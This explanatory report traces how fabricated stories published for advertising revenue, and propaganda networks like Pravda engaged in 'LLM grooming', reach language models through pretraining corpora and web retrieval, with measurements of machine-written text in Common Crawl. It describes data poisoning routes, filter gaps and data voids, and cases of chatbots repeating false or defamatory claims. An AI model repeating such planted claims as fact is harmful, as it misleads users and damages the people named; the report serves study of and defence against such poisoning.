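# How false web content published for advertising revenue changes what language models believe

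## How false stories published for money can reach a language model

Some websites publish invented stories about real people because each page visit earns advertising money. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of web text and often search the web while answering, so an invented story can end up in a chatbot's answer. Suppose one of these sites falsely reports that police arrested a little-known jazz drummer for fraud after a concert. Some months later, a festival organizer asks a chatbot about the drummer, and its answer includes the false claim about the arrest.

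The story could have reached that answer in two ways. In the training route, the model's developer collected the page along with billions of others and trained the model on them long before the organizer asked the question. In the retrieval route, the chatbot's software found the page through a web search after the organizer asked, and added the page's text to the model's input before the model answered. The organizer reads the same sentence either way, but the drummer's chances of getting rid of it depend heavily on the route.

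### Training and retrieval

Training starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches. Many developers begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and add material from other suppliers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a starting pool of 245 billion raw pages, far too many for people to read. A second program extracts the plain text of each page and discards menus and layout. Quality filters, made up of rules and classifiers, then remove some of the pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a pipeline whose filters include blocklists of web addresses, limits on length and repetition, a language check and a classifier that scores the text's quality. Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical documents.

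The remaining text is the pretraining corpus, the very large collection from which a model first learns. During training, the developer's software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the model assigns a higher probability to each next piece of text in the corpus. If the corpus includes the drummer's page, the model will assign a slightly higher probability to the sentence about the arrest, even though no step in this process checks whether police arrested anyone.

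Graf and colleagues write the chance of getting through as a product of probabilities. They studied comments that an outsider posts on other people's pages, so their first factor is the chance that a page accepts comments at all. The owner of a site has no such obstacle, which leaves two factors:

P(story in corpus) = P(crawler and extractor capture the text) × P(text survives filtering, given capture)

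A web page is far from certain to be crawled, or to be kept in a training corpus if it is. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines tools that feed junk to AI crawlers, including Nepenthes, which traps them in an endless maze of generated pages. Common Crawl had captured 53 pages of one such maze before FineWeb, a public pretraining corpus, was built from its data, and the researchers found only one of those pages in FineWeb.

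Retrieval can bring a false story to a model without changing its weights. The chatbot's software turns the question into a search query, fetches some of the pages that a search index returns, and gives the model passages from them. If the next user asks about the drummer with search switched off, the model gives a closed-book answer, which comes from training alone, so the page that misled the organizer doesn't affect it.

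A false story can reach a model quickly through retrieval. In *The AI Slop Loop*, lilyraynyc recounts that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results, presented an invented blog post as fact within 24 hours. Training is slower because it requires a crawl, preparation of the corpus and a training run. The version of FineWeb in the Nepenthes study contains crawls only up to June 2025, so a model can't learn from it about a story first published that July.

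False stories can last longer in a model's weights than in search results. A page can mislead a search-based answer only while the index holds the page or a copy of it, but text that a model has learned stays in the weights after the site is gone. Archived copies can also be used to train the next model. Developers sometimes keep repeated pages on purpose. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes removing near-duplicates only within each snapshot of the web, because similar pages that recur across snapshots were more likely to contain relevant facts, and the resulting models did better on tests of knowledge. That may well hold for the average page, but the same rule can also keep repeated copies of a fabricated story that stays online for a year.

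The remedies also differ. For retrieval, the site owner can delete the page, the search engine can drop it, or the chatbot's operator can exclude the site. Any of these works quickly once the responsible party agrees, but that party may not agree. In *An AI slop farm stole my identity*, the journalist Kayser-Bril (2025) describes finding machine-written articles under Kayser-Bril's own name on a content farm, a website that publishes large amounts of text to earn advertising revenue. Bing removed the articles from its index. Google refused and asked for proof that Kayser-Bril did not work there. For the training route, deleting the page does not change a model that has already learned from it. Graf and colleagues warn that a repair may require retraining the model from scratch, though developers can try methods that need less computation, such as further training on the correct fact.

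### Pages written for clicks

The subject here is the fabricated page, a web page that presents an invented claim about a real person or event as fact, where the publisher's motive is money. The money comes mostly from programmatic advertising, the automated buying of ad space, in which the advertiser usually does not choose the individual site. Hill and Hsu, reporting for the New York Times, describe how machine-written stories can outrank the journalism they copy and draw off advertising money that automated auctions assign without human oversight. Such a publisher wants visits. Whether a model later picks up the story makes no difference to the income, so any effect on models is a side effect. (The advertisements themselves hardly ever make the journey: Graf and colleagues found that their content does not appear in the plain text that crawling pipelines extract. The story goes in and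 the ad that paid for it stays out.)

Researchers usually have to infer a publisher's motive. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), a study of websites made mostly of machine-written text, reports that some "seem to farm ads for revenue" but leaves open who makes them and why. Motives are similarly uncertain on social media, where Silverman (2025), in *Celebrity slop*, identified more than 100 foreign-run Facebook pages spreading AI-made hoaxes about celebrities.

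Propaganda aimed at language models is different from false stories published for money. The best-known example is the Pravda network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), whose developers filtered the network out of their own training data, it published over 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone, apparently to flood the training data of language models rather than to reach readers. This tactic is called LLM grooming. Lawfare distinguishes it from cases in which false political stories spread so widely that they reach search results, and then chatbots, without anyone having targeted the chatbots.

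Two identical pages in identical places do the same damage to a language model whatever their publishers intended, because training and retrieval operate on text. But motive tends to influence the volume, topics and consistency of false stories, which do matter. A propaganda operation has reason to repeat one claim from many web addresses for months. A publisher who depends on advertising revenue has reason to drop a story as soon as visits fall, and can contradict it the next week. This is a reason for caution in applying the results of training experiments to stories published for advertising revenue, since researchers often repeat one false claim many times without contradicting it, which looks more like propaganda.

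A few false pages can dominate a subject on which little reliable text exists, known as a data void. In the audit *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims in April 2025. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim. The Pravda network was cited in 34 answers, nearly all of them to questions about details too obscure for the mainstream press to have covered. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focuses on such gaps and reports that two newer models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. The two percentages are not comparable, because the questions and models differ and GDI also counts contested claims, but both studies suggest that models are vulnerable where coverage is thin.

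A larger and more recent study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), found a different pattern in 18,263 answers from AI search assistants during the Latvian election campaign. Sources tied to hostile states appeared most often on well-documented topics, and the Pravda network accounted for 1% of those citations. The researchers attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages. The answers were generally factual, so the study is better evidence about which sources assistants cite than about false claims. For a false claim about a person, the data void is still the more likely danger. If only a dozen web pages mention the drummer, one fabricated page is a sizable share of what a model can learn or retrieve.

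### Measuring a model's belief

To find out whether false pages change a model, researchers need something more precise than a bad answer in a chat window. The usual term is model belief: a model's measurable preference for one statement over a competing one, stable across wordings. The term implies nothing about a mind. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, measure the preference as a log-likelihood difference:

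ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

Here p(answer | question) is the probability the model assigns to the answer as a continuation of the question, and the logarithm is natural. The result is positive if the model assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the false one, and negative if the reverse is true.

For the question "Did police ever arrest this drummer?", a model might give the true answer, "No", a probability of 0.02 and the false answer, "Yes", a probability of 0.08. The logarithms are about −3.91 and −2.53, so their difference, the score, is about −1.39. The score is negative because the model gives "Yes" four times the probability of "No". Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 would give the same score, because it depends only on their ratio.

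In the example, the other 0.90 of the probability goes to other continuations, perhaps "I have no information about" or "The drummer is best known for". So a negative score does not mean that the chatbot's answer to the organizer will mention an arrest. For this reason, Churina and colleagues also sort the model's written answers into correct, false and ambiguous.

Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an answer's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Churina and colleagues present this sum as making answers of different lengths comparable, but it does not correct for length. If every token had a probability of one half, a two-token answer would score 2.77 higher than a six-token answer only because it is shorter. The two answers being compared should therefore be about equally long.

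The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a test in which models answered multiple-choice questions in six versions each, the original and five paraphrases. On average, a model gave at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of the questions. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), which treated belief as a matter of degree, found that paraphrased questions got the same output 69.5% of the time on one dataset and only 25.8% on another. So a single −1.39 could reflect the fraud story or the wording of the question. The model might favor "Yes" after any question that begins "Did police ever", and an easy way to find out is to ask the same question about a musician who has never been the subject of such a story.

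Subtracting one answer's score from the other's somewhat reduces the effect of phrasing. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), choosing the most natural paraphrase of each answer raised the log-likelihood of both right and wrong answers. On one test, the average increase was 1.50 for right answers and 1.79 for wrong ones. Each increase is larger than the whole effect in the drummer example, but they differ by only 0.29, so subtraction cancels most of the shift. Averages can still hide large swings on single questions, and the remedy is to ask each question in many forms. Churina and colleagues used ten, including a direct question, a sentence to complete, a negated true-or-false statement and a multiple-choice list. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters (weights), which is small by current standards.

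### Three causes of a false answer

Even a stable preference for "Yes" would not prove that the fabricated page caused it. A model can also make a false statement about a person by mixing up two people or by generating a claim that appears in no source.

The false source in Kayser-Bril's case was a set of articles published under a stolen byline. Google News picked them up, and a directory of journalists copied them into Kayser-Bril's profile. When users then asked ChatGPT about Kayser-Bril, its answers gave a Bulgarian content farm as the employer. False sources can also be jokes with no dishonest intent. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, notes that Google's AI Overview once cited an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were factual.

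A language model can confuse two people even when every source is accurate. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google, alleging that an AI Overview falsely said MacIsaac had been convicted of sexual assault and other crimes. A First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert after seeing the summary and later apologized publicly, according to rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026). MacIsaac said the claims came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. If so, there was no false page to take down. MacIsaac dropped the suit in August 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026).

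A language model can invent a false claim that appears nowhere in its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, without web search, and got three different titles, all wrong. They attribute such errors to facts that follow no pattern and that the training text hardly mentions. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model that has seen the date once or never can only make a plausible guess. Their mathematics gives a rough minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model just after pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The drummer, with only a dozen pages about them, is the kind of person this happens to. Kalai and colleagues treat the copying of false training text as a separate problem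 ("garbage in, garbage out"), and they derive their minimum for a corpus that contains no errors, so removing every fabricated page from the web would not prevent these inventions.

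## Networks that fabricate stories about real people for advertising revenue

Many of the best-documented fabricated stories about named people come from publishers in Vietnam. Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, traced 340 Facebook pages, most with operators in Vietnam, that publish invented stories for readers in Canada, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe. The operators use the pages to draw readers to separate websites, where the full stories appear among advertisements.

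### A mostly Vietnamese network

Since 2025 the network's operators have published 355,296 posts, including 3,919 on May 4, 2026 alone. The median page has 11,000 followers. Users have reacted to, commented on or shared the posts more than 95 million times, an average of about 270 times per post.

Lavigne and colleagues checked 5,894 posts on the network's pages about Canadian news and found that 54% of them, roughly 3,200, were false or unsupported. Some of the unsupported stories may be true. The 54% can't be applied to all 355,296 posts, because the share could be higher or lower on the pages about celebrities and sports. The misleading posts typically attach an invented quote, statistic or dramatic scene to a real topic, so a reader who looks up the topic will find genuine coverage of it.

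Szeto, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Vietnamese firm targets Canadians with fake AI news for profit*, linked a Vietnamese company to such Facebook pages and websites. A commentary by Downes (2026) quotes the investigation's account of how the company, HTV, made money. Staff mass-produced stories with AI and posted them on Facebook with links to HTV's websites, where the articles carried advertisements for fungus medication, the Bank of Montreal and tourism in Nova Scotia. The bank probably didn't know its advertisements appeared there. Lavigne and colleagues found that companies and public bodies unknowingly fund the network they studied, through Google's advertising systems and other automated exchanges.

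A few people can produce a large number of fabricated stories. In *Vietnamese nepnieuwsfabrieken verklaren 70 BN'ers onterecht dood op Facebook* (November 2026), Vermanen, Druijf and colleagues counted 756 Dutch-language Facebook pages with at least 931,000 posts in two years. The operators falsely declared at least 70 Dutch and 20 Flemish celebrities dead, among them King Willem-Alexander and the former cyclist Eddy Merckx. The journalists attribute at least half of the pages and of the false death reports to BeeUp, a company in Hanoi with about 25 employees. If BeeUp also published half of the posts, each employee produced about 25 a day, including weekends. BeeUp's chief executive acknowledged that employees publish fake news and said that nobody checks the posts. The pages have a combined 8.7 million followers, but a sample suggested that many are fake, so follower counts are a poor measure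 of how many people read the stories.

Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026), an overview by an American fact-checking site, reports at least 300 similar pages aimed at Americans, with stories about more than 500 US celebrities. Some of these pages may also be in Lavigne and colleagues' count, so the two totals should not be added. Cambodia is another base. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) describes at least 500 Facebook pages and 39 websites that pose as American news outlets and earn money through AdSense, Google's service for selling ad space. Their posts mix death hoaxes and celebrity gossip with hostile stories about Muslims and immigrants. The evidence for the link to Cambodia is partial. Facebook disclosed administrators' locations for 119 of the pages, and 56 of those had at least one administrator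 in Cambodia.

Because so much of the content is political, some of the people affected doubt that money is the motive. In *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics*, Chen, Romero and Heung quote a spokesperson for One Nation, an Australian party, who called such pages "a clear case of foreign interference in domestic Australian politics". But Lavigne and colleagues found the same story attached to politicians from opposing parties. A publisher who wants clicks from both sides would do this, though so might someone who only wanted to spread distrust. Better evidence of a financial motive comes from BeeUp's chief executive, who told the Dutch journalists that the company works mainly on European countries because others bring in too little revenue.

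### One story, many names

The operators reuse the same story for many celebrities, changing only the name, to reach the fans of each. In *Posts Saying Your Favorite Celeb Went Live At 3 A.M*, Duke (2026) tracked a story, false in every version, in which a celebrity starts a livestream at 3 a.m. and reads out a threatening message. Duke found versions about more than 50 people, including Adele, Stephen King, Pope Leo XIV and Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister.

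The version about the singer P!nk gives the time of the livestream (3:07), the time the threat arrived (1:44) and the threat's exact words. Such details usually make a report more credible, but a language model can generate them with almost no extra effort. The headline of the linked article uses Cyrillic letters in place of similar-looking Latin ones, which Duke suggests may be meant to evade automated moderation. The substitution could also weaken what a language model learns about the singer, because "P!nk" spelled with a Cyrillic letter is a different string of characters.

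The operators also build templates around news events. After the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, they published fictional articles in which Dolly Parton, Elton John and many others called for a moment of silence or attended the funeral. Duke's *Beware Of Fake Fan Pages Spreading False Stories About Your Favorite Celebrities* describes the result as dozens of nearly identical stories that give different celebrities the same quotes or actions. Lead Stories published a fact check on the Kirk articles three days after the killing.

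A fabricated story is harder to spot when it begins with something true. The former rugby league player Nathan Merritt announced a terminal cancer diagnosis in March 2026. *Foreign disinformation operation targeting footy fans* (Reinwald and Banfield, 2026) reports that days later, friends and former teammates came across a false Facebook statement, supposedly from the family, confirming Merritt's death. Another player, Tui Kamikamica, went to hospital with a suspected stroke, and a viral post in the name of Kamikamica's club falsely announced the player's death. Kamikamica recovered and has medical clearance to play again. Anyone who searched for either player would have found genuine reports of the illness, which made the false report of a death look like the next development.

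Chen and colleagues, of the news agency AFP, also found pages that mixed real news with fabrications. One widespread false claim was that Pauline Hanson, One Nation's leader, had launched a $12 million lawsuit against the governing Labor Party. Another was that the swimmer Mollie O'Callaghan would give up the next Olympics if a transgender athlete could compete. Identical posts about the lawsuit appeared on Facebook pages about swimming and about tennis.

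Some of the fabricated stories are flattering. The British fact-checking organization Full Fact describes an apparently fictional story about the politician Nigel Farage's kindness to dogs in kennels. The story had an AI-made picture and drew more than 4,000 comments. Flattering stories may well stay online longer than hostile ones, since their subjects have little reason to complain.

The operators often contradict their own stories. On June 15, 2025, a Facebook page named Country Roots Revival falsely reported that Micky Dolenz, the last surviving member of the Monkees, had fallen at home and gone to hospital. Four days later the same page claimed that Dolenz had collapsed on stage. A July 8 story claimed that Dolenz was in hospital again, after an accident that followed a visit to flood victims in Texas. Duke happened to be sitting near Dolenz in a California restaurant during the supposed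 Texas emergency, and took a selfie with the musician. Dolenz posted a video telling fans that the stories were fake, but in October a related Facebook page falsely reported that Dolenz had been in a car crash in Mississippi.

The hoaxes about the talk-show host Stephen Colbert are also inconsistent. Silverman found one about a new show with the broadcaster Rachel Maddow and another about a new show with the congresswoman Jasmine Crockett. The Maddow version drew more than 200,000 reactions, comments and shares.

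### Fake obituaries of private people

Fake obituaries also target people with no public profile, including children and college students, as the journalist Mia Sato explains in Marketplace's *Why are fake obituaries cluttering Google — and upsetting loved ones?* (2024). The publishers look for a rise in searches for a name, even if the total is small. Such a name is usually a data void, so a new page can quickly reach the top of the results. Unlike a celebrity, the person usually has little other coverage to contradict the hoax.

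After Matthew Sachman died in an accident on New York City subway tracks, hoax obituaries flooded the search results, including one that falsely claimed someone had stabbed him to death, according to CNN's *Scammers posted obituaries declaring them dead. They were very much alive*. The New York Times traced one origin of the false reports to an internet marketer in India who did not know Sachman. The marketer monitors Google Trends, which shows what people are searching for, and looks for words such as "obituary", "accident" and "death". An AI tool then writes a blog post, which earns a few cents a month from advertisements. Nobody in this process needs to know how the person died, and a tool given little more than a name and the word "accident" is likely to make up the other details.

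Beth Mazur and Brian Vastag, former partners, wrote articles together and campaigned for people with chronic illnesses. Mazur died in December 2023. Days later, after an organization she had co-founded posted about her death, at least six obituaries falsely reported that Vastag had died too. Sato says that one website appeared to have asked ChatGPT to summarize an op-ed by the two of them. If so, the false claim may have been an accident, because the software could have mistaken both writers for the subjects of the obituary. Vastag told CNN that at least three or four people believed he had died.

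In January 2024, Deborah Vankin, a writer for the Los Angeles Times, also found several obituaries falsely reporting Vankin's death, along with videos in which "news anchors" discussed it. Vankin suspects that the publishers had noticed a jump in traffic to an article Vankin wrote about anxiety when driving on the freeway. So any sudden interest in a person may be enough to prompt such stories, even without a death in the news.

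In March 2024 Google announced new search policies against pages like these, which it described as "produced at scale with the primary intent of gaming search ranking". Most of the fake obituaries of Vankin and Vastag soon disappeared from search results, and a Google spokesperson told CNN that the company had significantly reduced obituary spam overall.

Mass-produced articles still appear in Google's services, however. In September 2026, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported that AI-written articles from Brown Brothers Media often took the top places in the "For You" tab of Google News, with many slight variations on the same story. Google seemed to take no lasting action until the investigation was published. These articles were not obituaries, so they don't show that obituary spam has returned, but they suggest that Google enforces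 its policies unevenly.

### What a page costs and what it earns

A page that earns a few cents a month is worth making only if it costs almost nothing. The most detailed cost figures come from AutoBait, a network of more than 200 websites whose operators left their prompts and settings readable in the websites' code. Researchers at DoubleVerify, a company that checks where online advertisements appear, found the code. In *Inside an AI Slop Factory*, Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026) put the cost at 4 cents per slide, which is a picture with a headline and a short paragraph. The longest articles had 56 slides:

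56 × $0.04 = $2.24

Their estimate of less than $2.25 per article page is based on this. They attribute the 4 cents to a text-to-image model, so a fabricated news story with a single picture would probably cost far less.

Each slide can hold eight ad banners, so a 56-slide article can hold 448, and the banners refresh every few seconds. If the operators receive $1 for every thousand ads shown, one reader who clicks through the whole article brings in about 45 cents, not counting refreshes. Five such readers cover the cost of making the article. At these prices, a publisher has no financial reason to pay someone to check a story, because checking it would cost more than writing it.

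AutoBait's article prompt has blanks for the title, summary length and number of slides. Its instructions are to evoke fear, anger, shock or relief in every paragraph and to give exact colors, objects and settings. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) points out that the prompt has no instructions about factual accuracy or sources. A separate template for trivia quizzes does require accurate questions. AutoBait's websites look like lifestyle blogs, and the sample headlines in the prompt are about moles and sores, so the network is better evidence of what a page costs than of false claims about named people.

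The operators also exploited reputations that other people had built. According to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation*, many of AutoBait's domains once hosted legitimate content, but their owners had let the registrations lapse. Whoever registers such a domain next can benefit from its history and remaining traffic. One of the websites was connected to a financial blogger who had died.

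In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report that Brown Brothers Media bought established publications on subjects such as space travel, parenting and business, then filled their websites with thousands of AI-generated articles a month. They also report plagiarism, fabrication and fake authors with false credentials. In 2025 the company said its network had passed 50 million page views a month, a figure outsiders can't easily verify. It began deleting large amounts of content when the journalists asked questions, and by September 30, 2026, it had stopped publishing, at least for the time being.

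One company has halted, but there has been rapid growth elsewhere. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports DoubleVerify's finding that monthly ad requests from low-quality AI-written websites rose about 4.5-fold, from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. An ad request is a web page's automatic call for an advertisement to fill a space. A single visitor can trigger dozens of them, so the total is not a count of readers or of false stories.

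DoubleVerify also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells a product that keeps advertisements off these websites. PPC Land notes that the company faces a class action over its statements about how well it detects bots. Some of the increase may come from better detection. The company's other figures also show growth, with more than five times as many such websites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier and four times the traffic. The growth is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

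### What a crawler can reach

Facebook shows most posts only to logged-in users, so a crawler such as Common Crawl's will miss most of the 355,296 posts. The linked websites earn money only from visitors, so they are open to everyone, and a crawler can save their pages. Search engines can find them too. An analyst told Chen and colleagues that the Australian websites were "designed for the algorithm in search engines to pick up".

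The number of posts is a poor guide to how many fabricated pages could enter a training corpus, because several posts can link to one article and the operators can put one article on several websites. The link under the story of Dolenz's Mississippi crash displayed one web address but led to another, so anyone who wanted to block the website would have had to follow the link first.

Many of the websites are also new. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate found registration dates for 33 of the domains in the Cambodia-linked network, all between December 2025 and October 2026, so a blocklist from mid-2025 would miss them. AutoBait's lapsed domains and the outlets that Brown Brothers Media bought may still be on old lists of trustworthy sites.

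The total volume is large, but it is spread over many people. The 3 a.m. story exists in more than 50 near-copies, and any one celebrity may appear in only a few of them. If a developer removes only identical texts from the corpus, every version stays, because each has a different name. If the developer also removes near-copies, perhaps only one version remains, with the false story about a single celebrity.

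When false stories contradict each other, their effect on a model is harder to predict. The stories about Dolenz describe four different accidents, so no single accident is repeated much. But in every version Dolenz is badly hurt or in an emergency, and in three of the four he is rushed to the hospital. A model trained on all of them might learn to associate Dolenz with medical emergencies without learning any one accident well.

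Publishers rarely correct the stories. After Sato contacted one obituary website about author photos that looked AI-generated, the site deleted those authors and all their articles. Meta removed 13 of the Australian-themed Facebook pages after AFP asked about them. Deleting a story stops it from spreading further from that source, but leaves no statement on the web that it was false.

Fact-checkers publish such statements, mostly about famous people. Lead Stories published more than 50 in the months leading up to the end of October 2025, according to Duke. Private people usually have to rely on family and friends. Vastag wrote Mazur's real obituary several weeks after the death, and when Sato last checked, it was near the top of the search results.

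## How much machine-written and false text is in Common Crawl

There seems to be no published estimate of how much of Common Crawl consists of stories fabricated for advertising revenue. Researchers have instead measured how much of the archive was written by language models, looked for pages from a few known propaganda sites in it, and compared which news sites block its crawler. Their results give a fair idea of how easily a fabricated page can enter the archive, and why it may still not reach a model's training data.

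### Machine-written text

The most careful estimate of machine-written text comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, and ran AI-text detectors on them, which are programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. They estimate that 23.6% of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from about 2% in December 2021.

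The web's best-connected sites are so few that a simple random sample would contain few of their pages. The researchers therefore sorted the domains in each crawl into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is high for a site if many high-scoring sites link to it. They sampled each tier separately and weighted the results to match the whole crawl. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), because detectors are unreliable on short passages. Only 58% of the archive's page captures are long enough, and the 23.6% applies to those.

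One of the two detectors, Open Pangram, is a small language model trained on labeled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-written text. The other, Binoculars, measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, since machine-written text tends to be more predictable. It needs no labeled examples. The researchers used Binoculars only on pages with some English, because in a test it caught 15% of the machine-written text in other languages.

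Both programs flag some pages written by people and miss some written by machines. To measure the false alarms, the researchers used the 30 crawls from before 2022, when the web held hardly any machine-written text, so any page flagged in those crawls was almost certainly written by a person. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the old English pages and 28.5% of the old pages that mix English with another language. As a check, the researchers ran a commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two.

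They measured the misses on collections of text whose authorship is known. On one of these, Open Pangram caught 72% of the AI-written English text. With both error rates, a simple formula turns the share of pages that a detector flags into an estimate of the true share:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If Open Pangram flagged 20% of a set of English pages, the estimated machine-written share would be (0.20 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or about 23%. This is higher than 20% because the detector would miss more machine-written pages than it would wrongly flag human-written ones. The researchers' statistical model makes the same kind of correction using both detectors together, allows for error rates that vary by kind of page, and gives a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%.

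The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, then faster, by 8.1 points a year, until August 2026. The share also varies across the web. The estimate is 11.6% in the most central tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's website. It is 27.5% in the least central tier, which contains 90% of all domains, including the sites of small businesses, local organizations and individuals. The two least central tiers together account for 79% of the increase since December 2021.

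The figure is 32.8% for pages only in English, almost twice the 17.0% for pages with no English. It is 29.5% for .com addresses and 5.8% for .gov addresses. A newly registered content farm with few links from other sites would usually be in one of the bottom tiers. Lapsed domains like those AutoBait's operators registered could rank higher, because other sites may still link to them.

The interval of 22.9% to 24.4% overstates how certain the result is, because the estimate depends almost entirely on one detector, Open Pangram. Binoculars was nearly useless on real web pages, flagging only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the most recent crawls.

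The researchers also had to assume how the detectors' accuracy changed once newer models began writing web pages. They assumed a single change after 2021, and 15 versions of their statistical model with that assumption gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. In a small pilot, they let the false-alarm rate keep drifting instead. Estimates for the end of the period then ranged from 9% to 22%, and the estimated share fell in the last crawls because the model treated the increase in flags as an increase in false alarms. Both assumptions fitted the pilot data about equally well.

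The growth is unlikely to be only an illusion of this kind. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classifies whole websites by combining Binoculars scores from 15 pages per site, so a few misses matter less. On a test set, this method wrongly labeled only 0.12% of human-written sites as mostly machine-written. Among 117,069 Common Crawl sites with enough prose to judge, the share that was mostly machine-written rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% between January and July 2026. He and Govindan regard 20.9% as a minimum because Binoculars often misses text from the newest models.

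For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram on 10,000 random English pages from the July 2026 crawl and found signs of AI authorship in only 10%. Because they sampled only English pages, the comparable figure is the 32.8% for English pages, which is about three times as high even though both teams used the same detector on the same archive.

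Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Bestvater and colleagues kept short pages, did not correct for the detector's errors, and chose a cutoff score that brought its results close to a commercial model's. Visokay and colleagues calculate that the detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English captures if they did not extract the main text first. That is still above 10%, so part of the difference remains unexplained.

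Page age also matters because every crawl contains many pages older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship in 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a machine-readable date, and Pew Research Center cautions that these are not a random subset of the web.

### Machine-written and false are different things

All these figures measure authorship, not accuracy. The least central tier includes a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant. If the restaurant's owner asks a chatbot to polish the description of the menu, the page counts as AI-edited even if every word is accurate. A hoax that someone typed by hand isn't counted, so the share of fabricated pages could be higher than 23.6%.

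*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. By the end of that period, about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. The study found no significant relationship between the amount of AI text in a month and that month's rate of false statements (a correlation of −0.19, with p = 0.27).

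This is weak evidence that machine-written pages are as accurate as others. The Decoder points out that the fact-checking covered only about 250 websites, or seven to eight for each month of the study. It also covered only claims that a checker could clearly refute, so a false obituary of a private person could easily pass.

There is somewhat better evidence about how mostly machine-written sites make money. The ones that He and Govindan identified sell goods and services more often than other sites do, and less often try to keep readers through subscriptions. They appear to earn their income from one-off visits, and many of them share an owner. A content farm would fit this description, but so would many honest online shops, and the study did not check whether the sites' claims were true.

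The same sites also appear in search results. When the researchers sent Bing 10,000 how-to queries in 2025, the top 20 results included at least one mostly machine-written site for about two-thirds of the queries. A chatbot that uses a similar search index could read these sites too.

### From the archive into a model

Researchers can look for false text in Common Crawl by starting from sites known to publish it. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, did this for state propaganda in an April 2026 audit, *Pravda in the pipeline*. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

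The site makes this easy by offering crawlers a sitemap, a file listing the addresses of its pages. Even so, the site was growing much faster than the archived part of it. An average crawl since 2019 contains 2.74 billion captures, so even if all 40,000 pages were in a single crawl, they would make up fewer than 1 in 60,000 of its captures. DFRLab predicts that this concentration "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but the audit did not test this prediction.

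It could not have done so with the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, because that model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles appeared. DFRLab tested older propaganda instead. A base model has not yet been trained to hold conversations, so it continues whatever text it receives. The testers gave Llama the opening sentence of an article and let it continue. If a model reproduces a long passage of the article word for word, the article or a copy of it was almost certainly in the training data.

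One of the test articles came from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Published in January 2023, it repeated a false Kremlin story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived the article at least 17 times that year, and Llama reproduced it almost word for word. DFRLab thinks the repeated archiving is the likely reason. Other websites may also have copied the article, so the text could have appeared more than 17 times in Llama's training data.

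By contrast, DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the long-running Russian operation Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl saved nearly 10,000 of the site's pages during 2023.

So a model does not necessarily learn a page that Common Crawl has archived. Meta may have filtered out the Reliable Russian News pages before training, or Llama may have trained on them without memorizing them. DFRLab's test can't show which. The number of archived pages is a poor guide to what a model learns. Common Crawl made thousands of captures of Reliable Russian News and only 17 of the RT article, but the thousands were spread across a whole site, while the 17 all contained the same text.

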